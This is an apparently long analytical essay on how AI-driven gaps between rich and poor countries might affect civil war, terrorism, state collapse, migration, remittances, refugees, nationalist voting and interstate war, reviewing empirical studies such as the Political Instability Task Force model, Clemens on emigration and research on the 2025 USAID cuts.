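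People might also change whom they compare themselves with. Gurr observes that the internet, social networks and air travel now carry ideas and activists across borders, and that skilled communicators can create a sense of common purpose among people in different countries. AI could help by translating their messages cheaply. A political movement might then turn envy into a claim of injustice by persuading people that rich countries had built AI from the whole world's writing and kept the profits.

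Even then, it is unclear why people would start a civil war. Fighting their own government would not raise their incomes toward California's, though they might still fight if they blamed it for the country having fallen behind. And because the gap with California affects every group in the country, it gives one group little reason to attack another.

Inequality between countries could contribute to war through money rather than resentment. Collier and Hoeffler found that countries with many emigrants in the United States had a higher risk of renewed war after an earlier one, and they suspect that emigrants were financing rebels. A wider income gap could increase both the number of emigrants and what each can afford to send. However, the result comes from only 29 wars and concerns countries that have already had a war.

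Direct evidence that a wider gap between countries causes rebellion is extremely thin, partly because the effect is hard to isolate. A country's distance from the United States, in logarithms, is:

gap = ln(US income per head) − ln(own income per head)

In any given year, every country's gap is measured from the same rich-country income, so the poorest countries are also the furthest behind. Fearon and Laitin's finding that poor countries have more civil wars would therefore look the same whether poverty or distance from rich countries caused the wars. Comparing one year with another helps little, because American growth widens the gap for every country at once. None of the four statistical studies of civil war tests one explanation against the other.

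### Terrorism

Resentment of rich countries seems more likely to lead to terrorism than to civil war, because terrorists can attack the countries they resent and terrorism requires far fewer people. If a wider gap drove one person in a million to violence, a country of 100 million would have 100 new attackers, too few for an opinion survey to detect. Evidence that most people ignore foreign incomes is therefore less reassuring about terrorism than about civil war.

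Still, the income gap alone cannot explain rebellion or terrorism, because men from the same town face the same gap and respond differently. Gurr points out that some young men in the Islamic world are drawn to groups like al-Qaeda, while others look for opportunities in cities, the Gulf states, Europe or North America. He puts more weight on group identity and on governments that deny people ordinary politics and protest, which pushes activists underground and can lead to terrorism.

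Statistical models of civil war are little help with attacks organised abroad. The conflict database that Buhaug and colleagues used counts the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a civil conflict in the United States, because the Pentagon was a government target. Their model, which included inequality among Americans, gave the country a 17% chance of a new conflict in that decade, the lowest estimate for any country where a new conflict began.

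Poverty and the gap between countries are different possible causes of terrorism. AI could make a poor country richer while widening its gap with the United States. Terrorism should then fall slightly if poverty causes it, but rise slightly if the gap does. Evidence that terrorists are richer or poorer than their neighbours would not settle whether the gap is a cause, because both live in the same country and so face the same gap.

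## What makes states collapse

A state fails when its government loses the ability to control its territory and provide basic order. This can happen from within, when the state can no longer pay or command the people who run it. In Somalia, the usual example of state failure, rebels drove out the president in 1991 and then fought one another, leaving the country without a working national government for years.

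Collapses as complete as Somalia's are too rare for statistical study, so researchers combine them with other political crises. The best-known model comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics funded by the CIA. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) counts civil wars, mass killings by governments, and "adverse regime changes", which include both the collapse of central authority and coups against democracies. It identifies 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003. Of these, 44 were regime changes alone, often with little bloodshed, so a warning from the model may refer to a crisis much milder than Somalia's.

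### A forecast from four predictors

Even under this broad definition, instability began in only 1.9% of country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year). Goldstone and colleagues therefore borrowed the case-control method, which medical researchers use to study rare diseases. They matched each country where instability began with three stable countries from the same region and year, then compared conditions two years before the onset. For example, if an African country fell into crisis in 1969, they compared its 1967 data with those of three African countries that stayed stable from 1965 to 1971. They had usable data for 117 crises.

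Four predictors were enough to forecast instability two years ahead. The table shows how much each one changes the odds of instability when the others stay the same. The first four rows compare types of government with full autocracy.

| Condition | Odds of instability | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial democracy with factionalism | 36.9 times as high | 13.5 to 101 |
| Partial autocracy | 6.4 times | 2.5 to 16 |
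| Partial democracy without factionalism | 6.2 times | 2.2 to 18 |
| Full democracy | 2.7 times (not significant) | 0.7 to 10 |
| Armed conflict in four or more neighbouring countries | 22 times | 3.4 to 142 |
| High infant mortality (75th percentile against 25th) | 6.6 times | 2.9 to 15 |
| Severe state-led discrimination against a minority | 1.9 times | 1.1 to 3.5 |

A partial democracy chooses its leader in competitive elections, but the elections are not fully free or political participation is not well established. Factionalism means that rival blocs treat politics as winner-take-all, as in Thailand before its 2006 coup. The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the factionalism score already reflects some low-level violence, so the model might partly be using violence to predict violence. When Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of unrest, the effect of regime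 type barely changed.

The model correctly classified about 80% of crises and about 80% of stable cases. Because stable years vastly outnumber crises, that accuracy still produces many false alarms. In a test covering 1995 to 2004, Goldstone and colleagues ranked every eligible country each year, using only earlier data to set the weights, and treated the top fifth as warnings. They gave warnings for 18 of 21 crises but also raised 233 false alarms. A country with a warning had about a 7% chance of a crisis that year, versus 0.3% for a country without one. Some of the false alarms may have been early, since almost half of the countries that entered the model's highest-risk tenth were estimated to have a crisis within five years.

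The test was also easier than a real forecast, because Goldstone and colleagues had chosen their four predictors using data that included most of the test period. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) later found that the model's accuracy peaked in 1995–2004 and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which struck autocracies that the model rated low-risk, explain only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems in models of armed conflict and nonviolent uprisings, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time. A model fitted to data from the Cold War and the 1990s may therefore miss a kind of crisis that AI makes more common.

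Newer systems mostly forecast violence rather than state failure. Researchers in Uppsala and Oslo run ViEWS, which publishes monthly forecasts of battle deaths up to three years ahead. It relies heavily on the locations of recent fighting, so it is good at predicting that a war will continue but much less useful for a peaceful country whose economy is starting to fail.

### What growth and inequality add

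Goldstone and colleagues tested dozens of other variables. Average income, economic growth over one year and five years, inflation, foreign aid per person and the Gini coefficient were all statistically insignificant once the model included the four predictors. These results don't support treating an economic slowdown, or inequality between individuals, as a useful warning of state failure. Discrimination, however, roughly tripled the odds of civil war, which fits the evidence that inequality between groups is more dangerous than inequality between individuals.

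This is weaker evidence against economic causes than it seems. Infant mortality is closely related to poverty, so it probably captures much of the effect of income. A recession might also destabilize a state by making its politics more factional, in which case adjusting for factionalism would hide the recession's effect. And a model that uses data from two years before a crisis can easily miss a sudden financial collapse.

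Like the studies of civil war, the model cannot separate being poor from being behind other countries. It measures infant mortality relative to the world average, but Goldstone and colleagues compared countries within the same year, when that average is the same for all of them and cancels out. The relative measure is therefore not evidence that falling behind is dangerous in itself.

### From lost income to an empty treasury

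AI could weaken a state through its public finances. If an export industry or a large group of workers loses income, tax revenue falls and debt becomes harder to service. The government may then cut salaries, subsidies or the security forces, and lose the support of the people who depended on them.

How much revenue a government loses depends on which incomes fall. In the poorest countries, most workers farm or trade informally and pay no income tax, so governments rely on sales taxes, import duties and taxes on a few large companies. An outsourcing industry that makes up 3% of the economy may supply more than 3% of tax revenue because its workers and purchases are easy to tax. It may instead supply less, since many governments attract exporters with tax holidays.

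Debt makes the loss harder to absorb. If a government's other spending equals its revenue, its debt as a share of GDP changes like this:

next year's debt ratio = this year's debt ratio × (1 + interest rate) ÷ (1 + growth rate)

A country with a debt of 60% of GDP, an interest rate of 6% and growth of 6% (both before adjusting for inflation) can keep its debt at 60% indefinitely. If growth drops to 3%, the debt reaches about 80% of GDP after ten years. An AI boom in rich countries could also add to the debt by pushing up interest rates worldwide, as companies borrow to build data centres. If the country's interest rate rose to 7% while growth stayed at 6%, its debt would reach about 66% of GDP in ten years. This is one of the few ways rapid growth abroad could strain a poor country's government even if its own economy kept growing as fast as before.

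A falling currency can do more immediate damage. Suppose GDP is 100 units, and a government collects 15 in revenue and pays 3 in interest, half of it in dollars. If GDP and revenue both fall by 4% and the dollar becomes 20% more expensive, revenue drops to 14.4 and interest rises to 3.3. That leaves 11.1 units for everything else instead of 12, a cut of 7.5%. The government can delay the cut by borrowing, but probably not for long if lenders have noticed its weaker finances.

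Many governments have little room to absorb such a loss. UNCTAD, the UN trade and development agency, calculated in 2025 that 3.4 billion people lived in countries that spent more on interest than on either health or education. Evidence that spending cuts provoke unrest comes mainly from richer countries. Ponticelli and Voth, in *Austerity and Anarchy*, found that cuts in European countries between 1919 and 2008 were followed by more riots, demonstrations and general strikes, while tax increases had little effect. But when Kenya's heavily indebted government tried to raise taxes in June 2024, protesters stormed parliament and dozens of people died. The president withdrew the tax bill and stayed in office.

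Unpaid soldiers are more dangerous to a government than protesters. In 2017 a slump in cocoa prices strained Côte d'Ivoire's budget, and soldiers mutinied over promised bonuses. The government found the money and the mutiny ended within days. A government under financial pressure tends to protect soldiers' pay before teachers' pay, which makes collapse less likely but can leave ordinary people much worse off.

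### Food prices and unrest

A weaker currency also makes imported food more expensive, often just when a government can no longer afford to subsidise it. In *Rising Food Prices, Food Price Volatility, and Social Unrest*, Bellemare (2015) studied monthly data from 1990 to 2011 and found that rising food prices increased social unrest, while volatile prices did not. Riots can also raise prices by disrupting food supplies, so he used natural disasters, which can reduce harvests for reasons unrelated to politics, to isolate the effect of prices on unrest.

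Food prices may not explain the whole effect, since a flood can also make people angry at a government that fails to help them. Bellemare also measured unrest by counting news reports worldwide, and a global count cannot identify which governments were in danger. A food riot is much less serious than state failure, and most governments survived the price spikes of 2008 and 2011. Some of those that fell in 2011, such as Tunisia's and Egypt's, had faced complaints about corruption and police brutality for years.

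### What happens when aid stops

Cuts in foreign aid are a more direct test of what happens when outside money disappears. Nielsen, Findley and colleagues (2011), in *Foreign Aid Shocks as a Cause of Violent Armed Conflict*, found that severe drops in aid made new conflicts more likely. They explain this with a commitment problem. When a government loses aid, rebels gain bargaining power and demand a larger share of what is left. The government can promise to keep paying them, but if aid returns it will be strong enough to break the promise, so the rebels may prefer to fight while it is weak. This explanation only works if the loss might be temporary. A government that AI had permanently impoverished would be less likely to recover and break its promise, so a deal with it might hold.

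Savun and Tirone, in *Exogenous Shocks, Foreign Aid, and Civil War*, used data from 1990 to 2004 and found that foreign aid appears to help prevent civil wars after economic shocks by supporting government spending. A country that lost an export industry to AI would therefore be in more danger of civil war if donors were cutting aid at the same time.

In January 2025 the Trump administration abruptly halted the work of USAID, the US aid agency. Domestic politics drove the decision, which makes it an unusually good natural experiment. LISER's *When aid stops overnight* reports that night-time light within a kilometre of affected sites in Africa fell by around 6%, which corresponds to roughly 1.4 percentage points less annual economic growth. By September 2025 an estimated 2.7 million more people faced acute food insecurity.

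Violence also increased after USAID was shut down. *Aiding peace or conflict?* (Rohner, Sunde and colleagues, 2026) compared African regions that had received a lot of USAID support with those that had received less. In the heavily supported regions, conflict events rose by 12.3%, battles by 7.3%, and protests and riots by 6.8%, according to Harris Public Policy's *Sudden USAID Cuts Fueled Rising Conflict Across Africa, New Study Finds* (2026). The two groups of regions had followed similar trends in the 11 months before the shutdown, which makes an unrelated cause less likely. The increase was smaller in countries that place stronger limits on their leaders' power.

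Other researchers found smaller effects. Tan, Amarasinghe and Ubilava (2026), in *Aid, Interrupted*, compared 44 countries in sub-Saharan Africa and estimated that conflict increased by roughly 5% in those more dependent on aid. The Center for Global Development's *US Aid Cuts Fueled Conflict in Africa* extended their analysis to the end of 2025 and to more than 700 regions, and again found increases of about 5% in both conflict events and deaths. Graham (2026), in *Aid shocks and political conflict*, also found more battles and riots, using an analysis he had registered in advance, which limits a researcher's freedom to pick the most striking result.

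The agreement between these studies is impressive, but they all compare places that lost a lot of aid with places that lost less. If armed groups moved into the places that lost more from the places that lost less, the studies would overstate the total increase in conflict. An older study by Nunn and Qian concluded instead that American food aid increased conflict, but the Center for Global Development notes that a replication found this result fragile.

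The effect on conflict is also modest. The Center for Global Development estimates that there were roughly 1,000 extra conflict deaths in 2025, while two of its researchers estimated that the aid cuts as a whole killed between 500,000 and 1 million people that year, mainly through the loss of health care and other direct help. None of these studies measures state failure. USAID mostly paid charities, contractors and international agencies rather than governments, so its closure is better evidence of what happens when people lose livelihoods and services than of what happens when governments lose revenue. The closure was also far more sudden than a loss of exports caused by AI would probably be.

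### States that broke and states that held

Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, followed nearly the whole fiscal route. Output at its state copper company, a main source of public revenue, fell by about 90% between the late 1980s and 1993. The government printed money to pay its bills, and inflation destroyed the value of wages. Soldiers looted Kinshasa in 1991, and did so again in 1993 after shopkeepers refused the new banknotes the soldiers had been paid in. Goldstone and colleagues list the country as a case of collapsed central authority. But President Mobutu Sese Seko and his allies had been stealing from the state for decades, so the government was already weak when it lost the copper revenue.

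Sri Lanka followed the same route without collapsing. Its government cut taxes sharply in 2019, and the pandemic then shut down tourism, a major source of foreign currency. In 2022, the country defaulted on its foreign debt. Fuel ran out, inflation approached 70%, and crowds occupied the president's residence until he fled and resigned. Parliament chose a successor within days, and voters replaced him in an orderly election two years later. The army stayed out of politics, even though a long civil war had ended only in 2009.

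Zambia and Ghana also defaulted, in 2020 and 2022, and in both countries the opposition then won an election and took office peacefully. Ethiopia defaulted in 2023, three years after its war in Tigray began. In these cases, default led to a change of government more readily than to state collapse, though it is clearly disastrous for public services and savings.

Venezuela's economy shrank by about three quarters between 2013 and 2021, a far larger loss than anyone has forecast from AI. Yet the country had no civil war, and Nicolás Maduro stayed in power throughout. He gave generals control of food distribution and parts of the oil and mining industries, so they had a lot to lose if he fell. Security forces killed thousands of people, and millions left the country instead of fighting.

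The Soviet Union broke up partly because it ran short of money. Yegor Gaidar, who ran Russia's economic reforms in the early 1990s, argued in *Collapse of an Empire* that the fall in oil prices in the mid-1980s left the government unable to pay for imported grain. Yet the failed coup of August 1991 killed only three protesters in Moscow, and most of the 15 republics separated peacefully. They already had borders and governments, so local leaders could take over a state instead of fighting to create one. By the end of 1994, five of the successor states had episodes on Goldstone and colleagues' list. All five involved war, and the one in Tajikistan killed tens of thousands of people, but the weapons the Soviet Union left behind were a larger danger to the world.

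The energy shock of 2026 is putting similar pressure on many governments, and the IMF and World Bank have warned of mounting debt. It is too soon to judge the result by counting defaults, which can take years. Sri Lanka defaulted more than two years after its revenue began to fall. Comparing Iraq and Kuwait may be more useful. Both economies are among the hardest hit by the war in the Middle East, and both governments get most of their revenue from oil. Kuwait has one of the world's largest sovereign wealth funds, while Iraq has to pay millions of salaries and pensions from much smaller reserves. If Iraq has serious unrest and Kuwait does not, the difference in savings will probably be part of the explanation, as will Iraq's armed factions.

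### Did inequality bring down earlier societies?

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp, a researcher on societal collapse, draws on the histories of hundreds of states over roughly 5,000 years. He argues that societies built on domination, which he calls "Goliaths", weaken as a small elite takes a growing share of wealth and power. Members of the elite compete with one another, corruption spreads, and ordinary people become poorer and less willing to defend the system. A drought, epidemic or invasion that the society might once have survived then brings it down. Kemp says collapse often helped ordinary people, who could escape taxes and forced labour, but he expects a modern collapse to be far worse because people depend on global supply chains and governments have nuclear weapons.

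Joseph Tainter objected to this kind of theory in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). Elites exploit people in nearly every hierarchical society, including those that last for centuries, so exploitation alone cannot explain why some collapse when they do. Tainter blamed the rising cost of solving problems with ever more officials, soldiers and rules. Kemp can answer that his theory concerns growth in inequality rather than its presence, but testing this requires measurements of inequality over time. For most ancient states, archaeologists have only rough clues, such as the sizes of houses and graves.

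The best statistical evidence on whether inequality makes states collapse is indirect. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes, Kemp and colleagues, 2023) studied 324 premodern states and found that the risk of a state ending rose over its first two centuries and then levelled off. Growing inequality could explain this pattern, but so could soil exhaustion or accumulating bureaucracy. Walter Scheidel's *The Great Leveler* (2017) documents how state collapse and other violent disasters reduced inequality, but finds no clear evidence that inequality regularly caused these disasters.

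Kemp's historical cases mostly concern inequality within a society, so they apply most directly to a country where a few people capture the gains from AI. He also describes today's states and corporations as parts of one global Goliath, which would make the gap between rich and poor countries a weakness within it. But Roman peasants paid Roman taxes and could refuse to fight for Rome. Most people in poor countries neither pay taxes to the United States nor serve in its army, so they have far fewer ways to weaken it by withdrawing their support.

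## How a wider income gap would change migration

People in a poor country have little influence over a rich one from a distance, but some can move there. A wider income gap means people gain more by moving, but it doesn't help them pay for the journey, which the poorest often can't afford.

Economic growth in a poor country can increase emigration, and a slump can keep people from leaving, because moving costs money. Suppose, using invented figures, a farm worker earns $2,000 a year, could earn $30,000 abroad, and would have to pay $5,000 for papers and travel. If he saves $100 a year, he needs 50 years to save enough. If AI raises the foreign wage to $33,000, he would gain $31,000 a year by moving rather than $28,000, but he still couldn't afford to go. If his own wage doubles to $4,000 instead, and he saves $1,000 of it each year, he can leave in five years and would still gain $26,000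 a year. A relative abroad might also lend him the money.

### Income and emigration

Clemens (2020), in *The Emigration Life Cycle*, describes the choice with a simple model:

ln(emigrants ÷ stayers) = α × (wage abroad − wage at home − cost of moving)

Here α measures how strongly people respond to money. If only the wage at home rises, fewer people leave. But as countries grow richer, their people usually get more schooling, which also raises the wage they could earn abroad and can make moving easier to afford. In a very poor country, these changes can outweigh the higher wage at home, so more people leave.

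Clemens used census and survey records of where people born in each developing country were living, about once a decade from 1960 to 2019. When a country's average income was about $1,000, adjusted for local prices, its emigrants equalled roughly 4% of its population. At $10,000, about the level of Jordan or the Philippines, they equalled 11%. The number living in rich countries rose more steeply, from 0.8% to 8.2% of the home country's population. Emigration rose more slowly above about $5,000 and fell beyond about $10,000.

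Clemens also followed countries over time and found that when a country below the turning point grew by 1%, its emigrants rose by about 0.35% as a share of its population, and its emigrants in rich countries rose by 0.74%. In some countries, such as Burkina Faso and Mozambique, the share of emigrants fell despite growth. European emigration to the Americas between 1850 and 1914 also rose with income at first, even though travel cost much more then and governments put up fewer barriers. Clemens concludes that travel costs and border policy explain little of the pattern. Growing numbers of young people, more schooling and the move out of farming seem to matter more, so the farm worker's savings explain only a small part of the rise in emigration.

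Benček and Schneiderheinze (2019) reached the opposite conclusion in *Higher economic growth in poor countries, lower migration flows to the OECD*. They studied 54 countries whose average income stayed below $7,000 from 1980 to 2014, and counted the people who left each year for 16 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Countries with 1% more GDP than others had about 0.8% more emigrants, as Clemens would expect, but when a country's own GDP rose by 1% over time, it tended to have about 0.5% fewer.

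### Why the two studies disagree

Comparing emigration across countries can confuse the effects of income with those of geography. Benček and Schneiderheinze found that 31% of poorer countries were landlocked, compared with 10% of other non-OECD countries. The poorer countries were also farther from rich countries and less likely to have been their colonies. Small places with unusually high emigration, such as Cape Verde and Barbados, account for much of the peak in emigration at middle incomes. Niger is landlocked, so its emigration may never resemble Cape Verde's, even if it grows richer.

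Following each country over time removes the influence of fixed traits, such as its coastline. Clemens's estimate shrinks by about a third when he does this but stays positive, so geography can't explain the whole disagreement.

Much of the remaining disagreement may come from what each study holds constant. Benček and Schneiderheinze adjust for population, so they estimate roughly what happens when a country's income rises for a few years and its population doesn't change. Clemens lets population and schooling change along with income because he regards them as part of development. Both could be right, since a better wage at home may persuade people to stay while development as a whole produces more people who are able and willing to leave. But this doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Benček and Schneiderheinze also found a negative effect of income on emigration in World Bank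 data going back to 1960, which resemble the data Clemens used.

Clemens has objected that their result doesn't match what happened in countries whose economies grew. According to The Correspondent's *How I ended up in a scientific spat about migration figures*, he charted countries whose income per head had doubled and found that emigration hadn't fallen over the long term in any of them. His objection is reasonable but not decisive, because those countries' populations were usually growing too, and travel was getting easier.

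The two sides disagree less about timing. Benček and Schneiderheinze apply their result to periods of five to ten years, but accept that higher incomes could increase emigration in the very long run. In *From Root Causes to Shared Gains*, Clemens (2025) says his claim concerns growth sustained over decades, and that sudden losses of income can cause spikes in emigration.

### What slower or faster growth would do

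If AI cut a poor country's growth from 4% to 3% a year for a decade, its income would end up about 9% lower than otherwise. About 5% more people would then leave for rich countries each year if Benček and Schneiderheinze are right, whereas about 7% fewer of its people would be living in rich countries if Clemens is right. In a country above the turning point, such as Mexico or Thailand, both studies suggest that slower growth would increase emigration.

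In the IMF's high case, AI instead raises incomes in low-income countries by 2.7% over ten years. Clemens's estimate then implies about 2% more emigrants living in rich countries, while Benček and Schneiderheinze's implies about 1% fewer people leaving each year. None of these calculations suggests a mass movement of people, though they all treat correlations as causes.

They also leave out the pull of higher wages abroad, which can increase migration from a country that falls behind without becoming poorer. An OECD paper, *International migration*, found that higher wages in the destination country are associated with more immigration, especially from middle-income countries. If AI raised wages in the United States, the number of people trying to move there would probably rise more in the Philippines or Mexico than in Niger.

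The strength of this pull is unclear from recent history. Clemens attributes a substantial part of today's migration pressure to poor countries' catch-up growth since the mid-1990s. But the absolute income gap kept widening during those years, and some of the pressure could come from that gap because it determines how much more a migrant can earn by moving.

Governments also decide how many people may enter. A Gallup survey published in 2018 found that more than 750 million people would move to another country if they could. Yet migrants made up only 3.5% of the world's population in 2019, up from 2.9% in 1990, according to the UN. If rich countries keep their visa limits, a wider income gap may leave more people waiting for visas, or lead more to cross borders illegally, without greatly increasing the number who settle.

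### People who flee

Refugees leave for different reasons from workers, and most of them don't get far. At the end of June 2026, 118.2 million people were living away from home because of conflict, persecution or serious disorder, according to UNHCR's *Figures at a glance* (UNHCR is the UN refugee agency). Of these, 69.4 million were still in their own country. Another 41.7 million were refugees, and 8.6 million were waiting for a decision on an asylum claim. (The groups overlap slightly.)

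About 65% of refugees live in a country next to their own, a figure that excludes the 6 million Palestinians in the care of a separate UN agency. Together with people displaced within their own country, these refugees make up nearly four fifths of all displaced people. Low- and middle-income countries host 71% of refugees. A crisis in a poor country therefore mainly burdens other poor countries.

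The total has been fairly steady recently. UNHCR's *Global Trends* (2026) reports that it fell by 4% in 2025, the first drop in a decade, because many people returned to Syria, Sudan and other countries, often to places that were still dangerous. In the first half of 2026, about 1.4 million people fled abroad and a similar number of refugees went home, according to UNHCR's *Mid-Year Trends*.

UNHCR leaves out people who move only because they are poor, so these counts can't show that violence causes most displacement. Better evidence comes from *Civil war violence and refugee outflows* (Fearon and Shaver, 2020), which estimates that doubling the number of conflict deaths in a year increases the number of refugees leaving that year by 40% on average. In Benček and Schneiderheinze's data, war is associated with about 65% more emigration to rich countries. By a rough comparison, a country's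 GDP would have to fall by about two thirds to have the same effect.

Venezuela's economy did shrink that much without a civil war, and the country is now one of six that together produce seven in ten refugees. The other five, Afghanistan, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria and Ukraine, have all had major wars. Unless AI causes an economic collapse as large as Venezuela's, it would have to make more people flee mainly by raising the risk of war or repression.

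### Migrant workers and the money they send home

How AI will affect demand for migrant workers is still conjecture. Rich countries are running short of workers. Clemens notes that in 20 years, without immigration, countries such as Italy and South Korea would have only 1.3 to 1.4 people of working age for each elderly person. AI could fill part of the shortage. Today's models can do more of a programmer's work than a carer's, so the first migrants to lose opportunities may be skilled ones, such as Indian software engineers. Demand for other migrants could rise, because richer households hire more cleaners and carers, and building data centres requires construction workers.

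Capable robots would threaten a much larger group. American farms have replaced migrant workers with machines before. From 1942 to 1964, the Bracero programme brought Mexican men to the United States for seasonal farm work. The government ended it in the hope of raising American farm workers' wages, but they did not rise as intended. Clemens, Lewis and Postel found that growers had adopted machines where they could and had cut back on some crops where they could not. Those growers turned to machines because they had lost their workers, whereas cheap robots might lead employers to stop hiring migrants who were still available.

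Remittances, the money that migrants send home, reached $685 billion in low- and middle-income countries in 2024, more than foreign direct investment and official aid combined. If AI reduced remittances by 5%, these countries would lose about $34 billion a year. If migrants' earnings instead rose by 5.4%, in line with American GDP in the IMF's high case, and migrants sent home the same share of their income, these countries would gain about $37 billion a year.

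In April 2020 the World Bank forecast that the pandemic would cut remittances by about 20%, but the recorded fall was around 2%. Many migrants kept their jobs in essential services or received government support, and some switched from carrying cash home to sending it through channels covered by official statistics. Workers whose occupations AI had permanently replaced would be less likely to recover quickly.

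A lasting loss of remittances could harm a country for decades. Clemens describes research on the Philippines during the 1997 Asian financial crisis, when exchange rates changed the value of migrants' pay by amounts that varied with where they worked. A change that raised remittances by 9.3% in the average province also raised income earned within the province by 5.7% two decades later. About a third of this gain came from investment in education. Researchers haven't established that a fall in remittances caused by AI would lower incomes by as much, but families who lost that money would have less to spend on schooling.

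Emigration may help to narrow the income gap. Clemens cites an estimate that income per head in low-income countries is 6.7% higher than it would be if nobody emigrated. A country can even end up with more skilled workers when some of them leave, because the chance of a job abroad encourages people to train. When the United States issued more visas to nurses from 2000 to 2007, so many Filipinos qualified as nurses that the Philippines ended up with more of them, even after subtracting those who left. If AI destroyed the jobs people hoped to get abroad, it could also remove their reason to train.

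### Do refugees spread war?

Civil wars cluster in certain regions, and refugees might be one reason. Salehyan and Gleditsch (2006), in *Refugees and the Spread of Civil War*, found that countries hosting more refugees from their neighbours had a higher risk of civil war. They stress that very few refugees take part in violence. But rebels can use refugee communities to find recruits and move weapons, and a large influx can upset the balance between ethnic groups or increase competition for jobs.

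The clearest example began in 1994, when people fled Rwanda after the genocide there and entered what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Armed men responsible for the genocide used the refugee camps as bases, and the fighting that followed helped start wars in 1996 and 1998. Refugees from Burundi, Rwanda and the Congo also moved into western Tanzania in those years and increased its population by more than half, but no civil war broke out there.

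Refugees usually flee to nearby countries, which may already be unstable for the same reasons as the country they left. Comparing whole countries can easily make this shared instability look like an effect of the refugees. In *Reexamining the Effect of Refugees on Civil Conflict*, Zhou and Shaver (2021) therefore studied individual provinces from 1990 to 2018, using the locations of 1,460 refugee camps and settlements. They found no evidence that hosting refugees started conflicts, prolonged them or made them deadlier. They also checked whether refugees were simply choosing safer provinces, and found that future refugee settlements did not predict present conflict.

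Some places that host refugees even became safer. In countries where all the refugee sites were in one province, that province was half as likely to have a new conflict as similar provinces in countries without refugees. Satellite images showed more light at night, a sign of economic development, in provinces with large, long-established and concentrated refugee populations. Zhou and Shaver think that aid, trade and a stronger government presence explain the improvement.

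Zhou and Shaver's evidence is better suited to finding local causes, but it doesn't fully refute the earlier study. They count visible refugee communities and leave out individuals scattered through large cities. A refugee crisis could also provoke fighting in another province, such as the one containing the capital. If aid has been preventing conflict, past patterns may not hold after the aid cuts of 2025. For global catastrophic risk, rare disasters also matter more than the average case. The wars that followed the Rwandan exodus drew in several neighbouring states and may have killed millions, mostly through hunger and disease.

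### Nationalist votes

In rich countries, the main political risk from immigration is a backlash among voters. Denmark is a good test because its government assigned refugees to municipalities almost at random from 1986 to 1998. In *Refugee Migration and Electoral Outcomes*, Dustmann, Vasiljeva and Damm found that in all but the most urban municipalities, a 1 percentage point increase in refugees' share of the population raised the vote for anti-immigration parties by about 1.2 points in national elections. In the biggest cities, a larger refugee share lowered the vote for those parties.

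The kind of contact residents have with refugees seems to affect support for the far right. In 2015, refugees crossing from Turkey landed on some Greek islands but not on others nearby. Dinas and colleagues found in *Waking Up the Golden Dawn* that the arrivals raised the vote for the extreme-right Golden Dawn party by about 2 percentage points, although most refugees soon moved on. In Upper Austria, Andreas Steinmayr found that far-right support rose in places that refugees only passed through but fell in places that housed them for months.

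Voters' reactions also depend on how educated the immigrants are. Moriconi, Peri and Turati studied elections in 12 European countries between 2007 and 2016, and found that less educated immigration was associated with more votes for nationalist positions, and highly educated immigration with fewer. If a wider income gap mostly attracts educated people from middle-income countries, the backlash could be weaker than the Danish results suggest.

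Even the Danish estimate implies only a small shift. Suppose people from poorer countries make up 10% of a rich country's population, and AI increases their number by 5%. Their share would then rise by about half a percentage point, which would add roughly 0.6 points to the nationalist vote. That could decide a close election, but it is far smaller than the swings of recent decades. The calculation does not cover a sudden crisis like the one in 2015, when pictures of crowded borders influenced voters in places where few refugees arrived.

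Such votes may also reduce international cooperation, but this is much less certain. The best evidence comes from cooperation on migration itself. The UN's 2018 Global Compact for Migration was not legally binding, but nationalist parties across Europe campaigned against it, and the largest party in Belgium's government left the coalition over it. The General Assembly still endorsed the compact by 152 votes to 5, with 12 abstentions. The United States, Hungary and Poland were among the five that voted against it.

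Brexit is a more ambiguous case. Immigration dominated much of the Leave campaign, but Becker, Fetzer and Novy's *Who Voted for Brexit?* found that local exposure to immigration explained relatively little of the vote compared with education and income. Britain gave up a great deal of economic cooperation by leaving the European Union, yet it hosted the first international summit on AI safety in 2023. Giorgia Meloni won power in Italy in 2022 promising to stop illegal immigration, then kept the country in NATO's coalition supporting Ukraine and made AI a theme of its G7 presidency. Donald Trump also campaigned on immigration, and he withdrew the United States from the Paris climate agreement twice. But he had other objections to that agreement, so we can't conclude that immigration caused the withdrawals.

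## Does a wider gap in power make war between states more likely?

Rich countries that pull further ahead can buy more and better weapons, which lowers a poor country's chance of winning a war against them. But a country with a higher average income isn't always more powerful. India scores far above Switzerland on CINC, the most widely used index of power, although the average Swiss earns more than 30 times as much as the average Indian. CINC is based on a country's shares of the world's military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, energy use, population and urban population. It leaves out chips and software, so studies that use it provide little evidence about a military advantage based on AI.

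### Equal and unequal rivals

According to balance-of-power theory, rough equality keeps the peace because no country is strong enough to impose its will on the others. A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler argued nearly the opposite in *The War Ledger* (1980). In their view, a dominant country arranges the international order to suit itself, and war becomes most likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with it. A wider gap between rich and poor countries would raise the risk of war if the first theory is right and lower it if the second is.

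The same data can support either theory, as Williams shows in *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook. In records of military confrontations between pairs of countries from 1816 to 2014, he found that the stronger country was more often the one that started a confrontation, but that unequal pairs had fewer confrontations than more evenly matched ones.

Williams was not sure why the results differed, but they could both be true if unequal countries have fewer confrontations and the stronger country starts most of them. For example, two equal countries might have ten confrontations in a century and start five each, while two unequal countries have six, of which the stronger starts four.

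Either way, the effect of a power gap is small. In Williams's first model, a country ten times as powerful as another has about 21% higher odds of starting a confrontation with it than an equally powerful country does. By comparison, being neighbours multiplies the odds by about 23.

Studies of wars have also found that the balance of power matters little. Bremer (1992), in *Dangerous Dyads*, found that wars between 1816 and 1965 were less likely when one country was overwhelmingly stronger, but this was the fifth most important of six conditions, well behind being neighbours. Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, questioned even this effect. New states tend to appear in clusters, as when an empire breaks up, so neighbours often have similar strength for generations and inherit similar disputes. Once he accounted for the conditions in which states had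 formed, equal power no longer predicted military disputes. He found no relationship between equal power and war from 1816 to 2001.

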